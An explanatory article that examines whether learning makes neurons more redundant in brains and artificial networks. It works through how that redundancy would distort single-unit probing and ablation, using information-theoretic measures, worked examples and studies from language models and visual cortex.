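# Does learning make neurons redundant, and does that mislead single-unit probing and ablation of neural networks?

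## Single units, probes and ablations

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Training sets the strengths of the connections, but no engineer decides what each unit is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Many study one unit at a time. They test whether they can predict some property of the input from the unit's value (probing), or they switch the unit off and see what happens to the output (ablation).

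Single-unit probing and ablation are easy to interpret if each piece of information is carried by only one unit, but harder if units are redundant, meaning that several carry the same information. Theories of the brain differ on whether learning makes neurons more or less redundant. If it makes them more redundant, and the same happens in artificial networks, many findings from single-unit studies may need to be re-examined.

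### Units, layers and activations

A *unit* is one neuron of a brain or one number inside an artificial network. Artificial networks stack their units in *layers*. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it from the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w and b are the weights and the constant set by training, and a is the unit's *activation*, its value for that input. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The closest equivalent of an activation in a brain is a neuron's firing rate.

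Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute activations for each one. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A "neuron" in a language model usually means a unit inside an MLP. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 MLP units in each, so Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) had 348,160 candidates when they looked for units that predict false answers in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

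### Probing one unit

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven language models for more than 100 properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Their procedure is a reasonable template for this kind of study.

1. Collect texts with labels, some Python and some not. Run the network on them and record the unit's activation, for instance its average over the tokens of each text.
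2. Fit a readout on part of the data. A linear readout that sees only one unit can do no more than pick a threshold and a side: above this value, call the text Python.
3. Score the readout on texts that played no part in the fitting.

Gurnee and colleagues score a readout by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of texts flagged as Python that are Python) and R is recall (the share of Python texts that the readout flags). A perfect readout scores 1. They first shortlist the units whose average activation differs most between the two labels, because nobody knows beforehand which unit to try.

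Most of the difficulty is in the first step. If the property is "this is the name of a politician" and the other examples are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person's name will score well, because very few random tokens are people's names.

A high score means that you could tell Python from other text using this unit's activation alone. It doesn't measure how many other units would do as well, or whether anything later in the network depends on this one.

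### Ablating one unit

An ablation is an experiment rather than a measurement. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, runs it again with one unit held at a replacement value and everything else computed as usual, and compares the outputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a part A of a model M as the gap

Δ = P(M without A) − P(M)

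where P is some measure of performance, such as the average loss (so a larger gap means more damage). The awkward phrase is "without A". A network has no "off" value for a unit, so the researcher has to write something in its place, and three choices are common.

| Ablation | Value written in place of the unit's activation |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The unit's average activation over a set of inputs |
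| Resample | The unit's activation on a different input, drawn at random |

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this to be a neutral state for the model. For a unit whose activation is usually around 5, 0 is very unusual. Mean and resample ablation keep the activation closer to its usual range, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is in English, the ablation preserves whatever the unit contributes to handling English in general.

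Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can do damage. It can delete information that later layers needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then compute as if the input had been different, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from the mean. So most of the damage that the standard methods measured here came from spoofing. The share may well differ for single units, which are much smaller parts of a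 model. Spoofing makes parts look more important than they are, while redundancy makes them look less important, as the example further down shows.

### Recording and lesions in the brain

Both methods have counterparts in neuroscience. In single-cell recording, an experimenter places a fine electrode beside a neuron and records its electrical spikes while the animal looks at something. *From Cats to the Cortex* reviews the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who used this method in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly in cats, and discovered cells that respond to edges of one particular orientation. Such experiments rested on the "neuron doctrine", which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes as the view that single neurons are both the structural and the functional units of the nervous system. Horace Barlow gave a strong version of it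 in 1972. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, he proposed that perceptions arise from the activity of rather few neurons in a very large, mostly silent population.

Brain lesions are the biological counterpart of ablation. The patient H.M. lost much of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, to surgery and afterwards had severe trouble forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* explains that researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories. Researchers who ablate part of a neural network reason the same way, attributing to that part whatever function the network loses.

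Network ablation works at a finer scale than brain lesions, though. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that technical limits make it difficult to silence one neuron in a living brain, whereas anyone can silence any unit in an artificial network exactly. This makes network ablation much more precise, but probably also more vulnerable to redundancy, because a lesion removes a whole neighbourhood of cells, including many that carry similar signals, while ablating one unit leaves all its near-duplicates in place.

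### The assumption of localised units

To go from a probe score of 0.95 to "this unit represents Python code", or from an ablation that didn't change the output to "this unit doesn't matter", a researcher has to assume that the information sits in particular units and not in others as well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that work on single units often assumes something similar, that a neuron is responsible for some clearly delineated part of the network's behaviour. Neuroscientists make the assumption too. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, list this assumption of localised function among the drawbacks of inference from lesions, and argue that, strictly, only tests of every combination of intact and damaged regions reveal what each region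 contributes. Eight regions would require 256 tests, but testing every combination of the 10,240 units in one Gemma layer is infeasible.

The assumption has some support. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablations of sets of task-selective neurons. Removing the neurons selective for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. However, these ablations removed sets of neurons, and a behaviour can be localized to a set without being localized to any single neuron in it.

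de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, asked about single units more directly. They matched each unit of one language model to its most similar unit in another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation, which blends all the units of a model together but preserves every distance between inputs. If individual units were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. It lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop, but one that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. So units do have some character of their own. Whether a unit is the only carrier of what it carries is a separate matter, and the rotation test doesn't address it.

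Ablation and recording can mislead for reasons other than redundancy. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip inside the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removal made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Some of the others mattered to only one game, because they implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game happened to need at start-up and another didn't. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would misdescribe what it does. Recording was also misleading, since some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen without being directly connected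 to it. In both cases, the transistors' functions didn't match the properties the experimenters tested.

### Two units with one signal

Redundancy breaks the assumption in a different way, even in a network with only two units. Suppose the network has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each unit has activation +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The next layer adds the two activations and produces a plural verb if the sum is positive.

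A probe of either unit scores perfectly. Now set the first unit to zero. The sum shrinks from ±2 to ±1, its sign stays the same, and every verb is still right. The same goes for the second unit. Only when both are at zero does the network have to guess. Each unit probes well, then, and neither matters when removed alone. (Mean ablation gives the same result if singular and plural are equally common. Resampling doesn't: half the time the borrowed value has the wrong sign, the two units cancel, and accuracy falls to 75%. That is spoofing, since the intact unit still carries the answer.)

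Suppose instead that the later layer ignores the first unit and reads only the second. A probe on the first unit still scores perfectly, and setting that unit to zero still changes nothing, but now the unit really is irrelevant. Probing and ablation can therefore give the same results for a unit with a working duplicate and a unit with no role at all.

This is why researchers distinguish *encoded* information from *used* information. A network encodes a property if a probe can read the property from its activations, and uses the property if its output depends on it. A network can encode a property without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties even from models that could not have used those properties for their task. A network can also use a property without needing a particular unit that encodes it. In the first version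 of the example, the network uses the subject's number, but removing either unit alone does not impair it.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 units in a layer of a multilingual version of the language model BERT by how strongly each responds to the gender of Spanish words. Setting the top 50 to zero made the model wrong on only 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 units towards their typical values for the opposite gender made it wrong on 49%, and in 37% of cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender. The later layers were clearly sensitive to those units, even though zeroing them had almost no effect. However, the shifts were as large as eight times the average difference between the genders, so the experiment is better evidence that these units can change the output than of how much the model normally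 relies on them.

### The four links

The claim that learning makes single-unit results misleading is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Learning makes units more redundant. Barlow's efficient-coding account predicts the opposite, that learning removes what neurons share. A Bayesian account predicts that learning spreads information across them, and recordings from monkey visual cortex, published in 2026, showed spreading.
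2. The same thing happens when artificial networks train. A monkey's cortex and a language model learn by different rules, so the monkey result can't settle this.
3. Redundancy changes what probes and ablations report. The two-unit network shows that it can, but real cases vary enormously. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six units that tolerates the loss of any one member, and another group, involved in copying from earlier text, in which the loss of one particular unit wrecks the prediction.
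4. Researchers then draw wrong conclusions. This is a claim about people, and a careful researcher can work with a redundant network without making any mistake.

A study by Cavus and colleagues is a good test case for the fourth claim. Earlier work had reported "hallucination neurons", a tiny set of units that predict when a model will answer falsely. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma with a classifier that keeps as few units as possible, and the units it kept did predict false answers. But 19 of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with some unit that the classifier had left out, and such classifiers tend to pick more or less arbitrarily among similar units. The results therefore support the claim that these units detect hallucination, but not the claim that hallucination is located in them.

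The third and fourth claims could hold without the first two. A network might be redundant from its random initialization, and single-unit results would then be just as misleading. Showing that single-unit methods are reliable would therefore take more than evidence that learning doesn't change redundancy. It would take evidence that trained networks have little redundancy, or that redundancy barely affects the results.

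## Measuring redundancy and what each unit carries

Researchers commonly use two measures of information to quantify redundancy in a network. Mutual information suits properties with separate labels, such as singular and plural, while linear Fisher information suits properties that vary continuously, such as the angle of a line. The two measures can give different results for the same units, so it matters which one a study used.

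### Mutual information

Suppose you have to guess a property Y of the input, and each label y has probability p(y). Your uncertainty is the entropy of Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which is 1 bit for two equally likely labels and 5 bits for 32. The *mutual information* between a unit's activation X and the property is the average amount by which seeing the activation reduces this uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

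Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A unit that always distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones carries 1 bit about number, and a unit whose activation is unrelated to number carries 0. A two-valued unit that classifies 90% of subjects correctly, and is wrong equally often for singular and plural subjects, carries only 0.53 bits.

Mutual information is an upper limit on what any probe can extract, and a simple probe may extract less. For example, if a unit's activation is near zero for plural subjects and either far above or far below zero for singular ones, it carries the full bit, but no single threshold separates plural from singular.

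### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Two units together carry I(X₁,X₂;Y), which follows from the same formula with the pair of activations in place of one. A framework named partial information decomposition divides this total into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is *redundant* information, which either unit provides alone. U₁ is *unique* information that only the first unit provides, and U₂ is unique information that only the second provides. S is *synergy*, which is available only from both units together. In the two-unit network that chose between singular and plural verbs, the whole bit is redundant. Suppose instead that each unit is a coin flip and the subject is plural exactly when the two flips differ. Neither unit alone provides any information about whether the subject is plural, so the whole bit is synergy.

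The trouble is that an experimenter can't measure the four parts directly. The first unit alone carries R + U₁, the second R + U₂, and the pair carries the total. That gives three measurements for four unknowns, and all they settle about redundancy and synergy is the difference:

I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R − S

A result of zero could mean that the units have nothing in common, or that they share one bit and hold another in synergy.

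To separate R from S, researchers have to define redundancy independently, and they don't agree on how. *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) compared six definitions on a case where two noisy units respond to two independent features, so intuitively they share nothing. Four of the six still gave positive redundancy, and under one of those, everything in each unit was redundant. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for two units to 18 for three and 7,579 for five.

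### Degree of redundancy and degree of vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, get around both problems with two averages that come out the same under every definition. They have applied these to trained networks as well as to small examples. The *degree of redundancy* is

r = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

that is, the information in each unit alone, added up over all units, divided by the information in the whole population X. The sum counts a piece of information once for every unit that provides it alone. So r is the average number of single units from which you could read a piece of the population's information.

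The *degree of vulnerability* is

v = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y | all other units) / I(X;Y)

Each term in this sum is the information unit j adds when you know all the other units, which is also what the population loses if unit j disappears. So v is the average number of units whose loss alone would destroy a given piece of the information.

Three small systems, each with three units and a one-bit property Y, illustrate the measures. In the first, every unit is a copy of Y. In the second, a three-way XOR, the units are coin flips and Y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. In the third, one unit equals Y and the other two are unrelated to it.

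| System | Information in each unit alone | Information lost with each unit | r | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Three-way XOR | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One informative unit | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum in r adds up what ideal single-unit probes would find. The sum in v adds up the losses that single-unit ablations would cause if whatever reads the units could adapt perfectly to each ablation. The later layers of a trained network can't adapt because their weights are fixed after training. They are a *frozen readout*, so an ablation can do damage even when v is zero and the remaining units still hold all the information.

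### Why the two measures can move together

If two or more units each provide a piece of information, losing any one unit cannot destroy it. But information that cannot be read from any single unit can also survive the loss of any one unit, so v is not simply the reverse of r, even though the first two systems in the table make it look that way.

For example, let the label Y and a number K be independent, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Set three units to K, K + Y and K + 2Y, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Each unit alone is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever the label, so r = 0. Any two units determine Y (subtracting the first from the second gives it, for instance), so no single unit is critical and v = 0. The three units together carry the label perfectly, but single-unit probes would find nothing, and neither would single-unit ablations if the readout adapts.

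A researcher could easily mistake the Hamming (7,4) code, which Gutknecht and colleagues analyse, for a case of localized information. The code adds three check bits to a four-bit message so that the receiver can correct any single error. If the seven received bits are the units and one of the message bits is the property, then without noise one unit provides that bit perfectly and no other unit provides anything alone, so r = 1, exactly as for the single informative unit in the table. But the other six units together determine the bit, so v = 0 rather than 1. A probe would pick out one unit and find nothing in the rest, but that unit is dispensable. When the channel is noisy, r and v both change, and over a range of noise levels they rise together.

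Both measures are averages, so they can hide a mixture of synergy and redundancy. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four units that encode a two-bit property. Two units hold one bit in synergy, and the other two each hold a copy of the other bit. Measured across all four units together, r = 1 and v = 1, the same as if each bit had a single unit to itself. Measured separately, the synergistic pair has r = 0 and v = 2, and the copies have r = 2 and v = 0.

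### Linear Fisher information

If you show an animal the same line many times, a neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial around some average. If you tilt the line slightly, the average moves. How well you can detect the tilt depends on how far the average moves compared with the noise. *Linear Fisher information* measures this for a whole population. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, give the formula

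I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

where f′ lists how much each unit's average response changes per unit of change in the stimulus. Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere.

For one unit, the formula reduces to f′²/σ². If a neuron fires 2 more spikes for every degree of tilt, and its spike count has a standard deviation of 4, the formula gives 2²/4² = 0.25. The inverse, 4, is the variance of the best linear estimate of the angle from this neuron alone, so that estimate has a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

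Linear Fisher information measures only the information that a linear decoder can extract. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that neurons in the primary visual cortex carry information about faces, but extracting it takes elaborate nonlinear processing, so their linear Fisher information about faces is low. The measure also misses XOR-style synergy entirely, because no unit's average response changes with the property.

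*I_real* is the linear Fisher information of a population with its correlations intact. To obtain *I_shuffle*, researchers take all the trials with the same stimulus and shuffle each unit's responses among them, separately for each unit. Every unit keeps its average and its variance, but its response on trial 7 now sits beside another unit's response from some other trial, which destroys the correlations. The information in uncorrelated units simply adds up:

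I_shuffle = Σ f′ᵢ²/σᵢ²

I_shuffle is therefore the sum of what the units carry singly. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, measure redundancy as I_shuffle − I_real. (The ratio I_shuffle/I_real has the same form as the degree of redundancy, a sum over single units divided by the total.)

This difference can be negative, because correlated noise sometimes helps. Suppose two units have noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a small change in the stimulus moves each unit's average by 1. I_shuffle is 2. If both averages move up, I_real is 2/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33, and the units are redundant. If one moves up and the other down, I_real is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, because subtracting one unit from the other cancels much of the noise while adding the signals. So you can't tell how redundant a population is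 from the average correlation between its units.

Estimates of I_real are also biased when trials are scarce. Plugging measured averages and covariances directly into the formula gives too high a value, partly because squaring turns measurement errors of either sign into apparent signal. Training a decoder and testing it on fresh trials gives too low a value, because the decoder overfits. Kanitscheider and colleagues derived a correction for the formula and tested it on 50 simulated neurons with 250 trials per stimulus. The corrected estimate was within 11% of the true value, and the decoder's was within 24%. Liu and colleagues use a version of this correction.

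### Information-limiting correlations

Pooling enough units averages out their noise if that noise is independent. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, argued that correlated noise makes pooling less useful, which could explain why an animal's judgement is often little better than that of one of its neurons. *Information-limiting correlations* (2014) then showed that correlations limit the information in a large population only when the covariance between two units' noise is proportional to the product of their f′ values, the slopes of their tuning curves.

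Imagine that the line on the screen wobbles from trial to trial by a random angle with variance ε. Every neuron responds to the wobble just as it would to a deliberate tilt, so no readout can tell them apart, no matter how many neurons it has. If the population would carry I₀ without the wobble, it carries

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

with it. However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε. These are *information-limiting correlations*: shared variability that looks like a change in the stimulus.

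A population can be redundant without having such a ceiling, and whether real populations have one is disputed. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded about 300 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex, fitted a curve that levels off, and predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information about a moving pattern's direction. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed around 20,000 neurons per mouse and concluded that information keeps growing without limit, though more slowly than the number of neurons. The newer analysis used far more neurons, but both extrapolate beyond what anyone has recorded. In both analyses, correlations make each additional neuron add less information, which matters more for interpreting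 single units than whether a ceiling exists.

### Ten units with the same total

A population of ten interchangeable units shows what redundancy does to single-unit results. Each unit alone carries linear Fisher information J, and the noise of every pair of units has correlation c. Since the units are alike, the best linear readout simply adds them. With n units, the average of the sum moves n times as far as one unit's average, and the variance of the sum is n(1 + (n − 1)c) times one unit's variance. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

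I(n) = nJ / (1 + (n − 1)c)

When the units are independent, with J = 1 and c = 0, the total is 10. Removing one unit leaves 9, a loss of 10%.

Now let the units share information. Replace each activation with two-thirds of itself plus one-third of the average of all ten. Each unit's average response still moves as far as before when the stimulus changes, but its noise variance halves, because the group average is much less noisy than any one unit. J therefore doubles to 2. All the units now contain the same group average, so their noise is correlated, with c = 1/9. The total is

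10 × 2 / (1 + 9 × 1/9) = 20/2 = 10

exactly as before. It has to be, since you could undo the mixing and recover the original activations. If you remove one unit, the other nine carry 9 × 2/(1 + 8/9) = 9.53, a loss of 4.7%.

So after the mixing, a single-unit probe finds twice as much information as before and an ablation does roughly half as much damage, although the population as a whole carries the same amount of information.

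Redundancy can also grow without any unit becoming more informative. If we return to the independent units, keep J at 1, and replace a ninth of each unit's noise variance with noise that all ten share, the correlation is again 1/9, but the total now falls to 10/2 = 5.

| | Independent units | Units that share information | Units that share noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J, information in one unit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
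| c, correlation | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| I_shuffle | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| I_real | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| I_shuffle − I_real | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Loss when one unit goes | 10% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The percentage loss is the same in the last two columns because it depends only on c and the number of units. The loss from ablation can therefore fall, and I_shuffle − I_real can rise, whether units share information or only noise. Telling these cases apart requires J and I_real. Liu and colleagues use this contrast to separate theories of learning. If the information each neuron can carry is fixed, more redundancy means a smaller total, whereas if learning spreads information across neurons, each neuron ends up carrying more.

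*The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) describes positive correlation as reducing a population's effective size. Ten units with c = 1/9 carry as much as five independent units with the same J. At c = 1 all the units behave identically, and the whole population carries J, the same as one unit. Whether that is bad depends on how the units became identical. Suppose ten units start out independent, each with J = 1. If they came to share all their noise, the total would fall from 10 to 1. If each instead replaced its activation with the group average, every unit would carry 10, and you could remove any nine without losing anything.

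Information doubles in this example, but accuracy changes much less. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the task is to tell apart two stimuli that differ by 2. A threshold on a single unit is right 84% of the time when J = 1 and 92% when J = 2. All ten units together are right 99.92% of the time, whether they are independent or share information. Removing one unit lowers this to 99.87% if the units are independent and 99.90% if they share information. Anyone who measured only accuracy would probably conclude that no unit mattered in either population.

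The example also suits ablation unusually well because its units are interchangeable, which is rarely true of trained networks. Equal weights are still best for the nine units that remain, so a frozen readout does as well as a refitted one, provided that the ablation replaces the missing unit's output with its average.

### The ceiling effect

For the ten independent units, I_shuffle − I_real is zero because it measures the effect of correlated noise, and these units have none. Their degree of redundancy, which measures how many units carry the same information, can still be high. If the property is just which of those two stimuli appeared, each unit carries about 0.49 bits and the ten together carry almost the full 1 bit, so the degree of redundancy is close to 5. With only 1 bit to know, ten fairly informative units must overlap.

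This is the *ceiling effect*. With a finite set of labels, a population can't carry more than H, the entropy of the labels, so some overlap arises by chance. Samengo, in *Independent neurons representing a finite set of stimuli*, worked out how much to expect. Suppose that each unit carries an amount I(1), and that this is a random portion of the H bits there are to know. Then any two units overlap, on average, in a fraction I(1)/H of what each carries, and N units together carry

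I(N) = H [1 − (1 − I(1)/H)ᴺ]

because each new unit adds only the part of its information that the others haven't already supplied.

The choice of labels alone can therefore change the degree of redundancy a great deal. If ten units each carry 0.3 bits and overlap by chance, the degree of redundancy is 3.1 with two equally likely labels, but only 1.3 with 32. Learning can also change it, even if the overlap stays random throughout. With two labels, if training raises what each of ten units carries from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, the degree of redundancy rises from 1.5 to 5.0.

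Raw redundancy therefore needs a baseline. Samengo describes how Gawne and Richmond recorded pairs of neighbouring neurons responding to stimuli with an entropy of 5 bits. Each neuron carried 0.23 bits on average, so they would overlap by about 5% by chance. The measured overlap was 20%, which is evidence that neighbours share information. With only two labels, the chance level would have been 23%, so an overlap of 20% would not have been evidence of sharing.

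Samengo's formula is a rough baseline, since real units don't carry random portions of the available information. A more direct baseline comes from shuffling each unit's activations among inputs with the same label and recomputing the degree of redundancy. Shuffling doesn't change the information each unit carries about the label, so any difference in redundancy comes from correlations between units.

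## Two accounts of what learning does to redundancy

The efficient-coding and Bayesian accounts differ on learning because they assume sensory neurons do different things. Barlow proposed that these neurons remove repetition from their input, whereas in the Bayesian account, perception is statistical inference and neurons pass evidence to one another.

### Barlow's 1961 hypothesis

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, suggested that the relays along sensory pathways recode messages so that their redundancy falls while comparatively little information is lost. His analogy was an editor, who can reject a story if someone has already told it. He defined redundancy as

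1 − H/C

where H is the rate at which a set of nerve fibres carries information and C is the highest rate those fibres could manage. Suppose two fibres always fire together, and each is active in half of all time intervals. Together they carry 1 bit per interval and could carry 2, so their redundancy is one half. Moving the message onto a single fibre brings the redundancy to zero and loses nothing, because the first fibre tells you exactly what the second would have done.

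Barlow's redundancy differs somewhat from the redundancy between units measured in the previous section, because a single fibre can be redundant by his formula even if it shares nothing with any other fibre. A fibre that fires in 1% of intervals carries at most 0.08 bits per interval, so if it could carry 1 bit, it is 92% redundant. The figure falls to zero if you count the low firing rate as a limit on capacity, which his 1961 formula allows. He also assumed that nerve fibres are noiseless, which matters a great deal. He knew this was false but thought noise would obscure the point.

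### Whitening natural images

The standard example is the retina. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so neighbouring photoreceptors send similar signals. *Whitening* is a transformation that removes such correlations and gives every output the same variance.

Take two neighbouring photoreceptors, x₁ and x₂, whose signals have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Their sum and their difference are uncorrelated, but very unequal: after dividing both by √2, the sum has variance 1.8 and the difference only 0.2. Whitening shrinks the sum and amplifies the difference until both have variance 1. Converting back to one output per photoreceptor gives

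y₁ = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂

y₂ = 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁

Each of the two neighbouring photoreceptors excites its own output and inhibits the other's. The two outputs are uncorrelated, and you can still recover both inputs from them. Retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, have a similar arrangement. Light at the centre of a cell's receptive field (the patch it responds to) has the opposite effect to light around the edge. *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues, 2005) credits Atick, Redlich and van Hateren with the idea that this arrangement decorrelates natural scenes.

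Whitening removes only correlations between pairs of points. Edges and moving objects in natural scenes create more complicated regularities, and it isn't clear that the retina can remove those.

### Why an efficient code keeps some redundancy

Whitening works well only if the photoreceptors are fairly accurate. Suppose each one adds independent noise with variance 0.5, which makes up a third of the variance of its response. In the difference between the two responses, the noise has variance 0.5 and the real signal only 0.2, and whitening amplifies both. Noise then makes up 58% of the variance of each whitened output.

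A ganglion cell has a limited range of firing rates, and amplified noise takes up range that the signal could have used. A code that maximizes information would therefore amplify the difference less and leave the outputs positively correlated. If the input is noisy enough, as it might be in dim light, it's better to add neighbouring signals than to subtract them. Puchalla and colleagues point out that formal theories of efficient coding predict complete removal of redundancy only when noise is negligible.

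Noise in the ganglion cells themselves is another reason for redundancy, since a later area can correct one cell's errors if other cells carry the same information. Schneidman (2016), in *Towards the design principles of neural population codes*, adds that redundancy makes a code learnable from examples. A large population may never repeat a pattern of activity exactly, so whatever reads the code has to generalize from earlier patterns, which is possible only if the patterns have some structure.

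So finding some redundancy in the brain isn't evidence against efficient coding. To test that theory, you'd need to know how noisy the neurons are and how much redundancy would be best given that noise.

### Redundancy in the retina and the cortex

Puchalla and colleagues projected natural movies onto salamander retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells. For each of 1,838 pairs of cells, they calculated redundancy minus synergy and divided the difference by the information in the less informative cell.

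Most pairs of cells were nearly independent, even when close together, although a few nearby pairs overlapped by about 50%. Pairs that overlapped by more than 5% averaged about 14% for close neighbours and 7% for cells half a millimetre apart. These overlaps are small, but a typical cell had about 114 such partners. Adding up the overlaps, Puchalla and colleagues estimated a degree of redundancy of around 10, meaning that the population represents a typical cell's information about ten times over.

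Small overlaps can add up to this much for the same reason as in Samengo's formula. If every pair in a population overlaps by 10% at random, 100 neurons carry only about as much information as ten independent ones. The tenfold estimate is extrapolated from pairs in this way, since nobody recorded a cell together with all its partners. It also depends on the threshold, falling to sixfold when only pairs with more than 10% redundancy are counted.

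Most of the redundancy seems to come from the retina's wiring, since many cells respond to the same small part of the image. Correlations in natural scenes that the retina had failed to remove were not the main source. When the researchers replaced the movies with flickering checkerboards, which have almost no such correlations, the estimate barely changed (10.8 instead of 11.0). Cells whose receptive-field centres did not overlap were mostly independent, as Barlow's hypothesis would suggest.

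Pairs of neurons in the cortex overlap by similar amounts. Puchalla and colleagues cite work by Reich and Victor that found overlaps of up to about 50% in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Gawne and Richmond's pairs, which overlapped by 20% on average, came from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. If every pair of neurons in that area overlapped by 20%, and the overlaps were random, the whole area could carry at most five neurons' worth of information. At 0.23 bits per neuron, that's about 1.2 bits, far less than the 5 bits in the stimuli. A monkey can presumably tell more of the stimuli apart than 1.2 bits would allow, so neurons that aren't neighbours probably overlap less.

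None of these measurements followed animals as they learned. They show that redundancy is common, which both accounts can accept.

### Barlow's revision

Forty years after his original paper, Barlow (2001) concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to emphasize compression and the use of fewer neurons. He gave two main reasons.

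One was anatomical. The two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, but primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Barlow had once hoped that most of these neurons were almost always silent, which would have kept the cortex's capacity low, but later recordings gave no convincing evidence of a large population of silent neurons. If capacity rises at later stages and processing can't create information, redundancy in the sense of 1 − H/C must rise too. This alone doesn't show that cortical neurons duplicate one another, because neurons can have spare capacity without sharing information.

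The other reason was that compressed codes are bad for learning. To learn that an event predicts food, an animal has to keep track of how often the event occurs. In a compressed code, each neuron is active for a large share of the possible inputs, so no neuron's activity gives an accurate count of any one of them. Ten binary units can give each of 1,024 inputs its own pattern. But in the simpler of two models that Barlow cites from his work with Gardner-Medwin, reliably and efficiently counting how often each input occurs takes roughly as many units as there are inputs, so about 1,024.

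Barlow therefore changed the goal from reducing redundancy to making it explicit. Ideally, each unit would stand for an object or event that the animal needs to know about, few units would be active at once, and units would be active independently of one another in the animal's normal environment. How often a unit fires would then directly show how common what it stands for is. He also argued that neural activity should be thought of as an estimate of the probability of some hypothesis about the environment, because an animal needs such probabilities to choose what to do.

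That is close to the Bayesian account. Barlow still wanted as little hidden dependence between units as possible, so he didn't predict that learning would make neurons share evidence. But the view that sensory systems should minimize redundancy fits his position in 1961 much better than his position in 2001.

### Extending the idea to learning and attention

The 1961 hypothesis was about what sensory relays do, not what happens when an adult animal practises a task. It relates to learning because what counts as redundant depends on what the animal already knows. In his later paper, Barlow notes that features of the input become redundant once an animal has learned enough to predict them.

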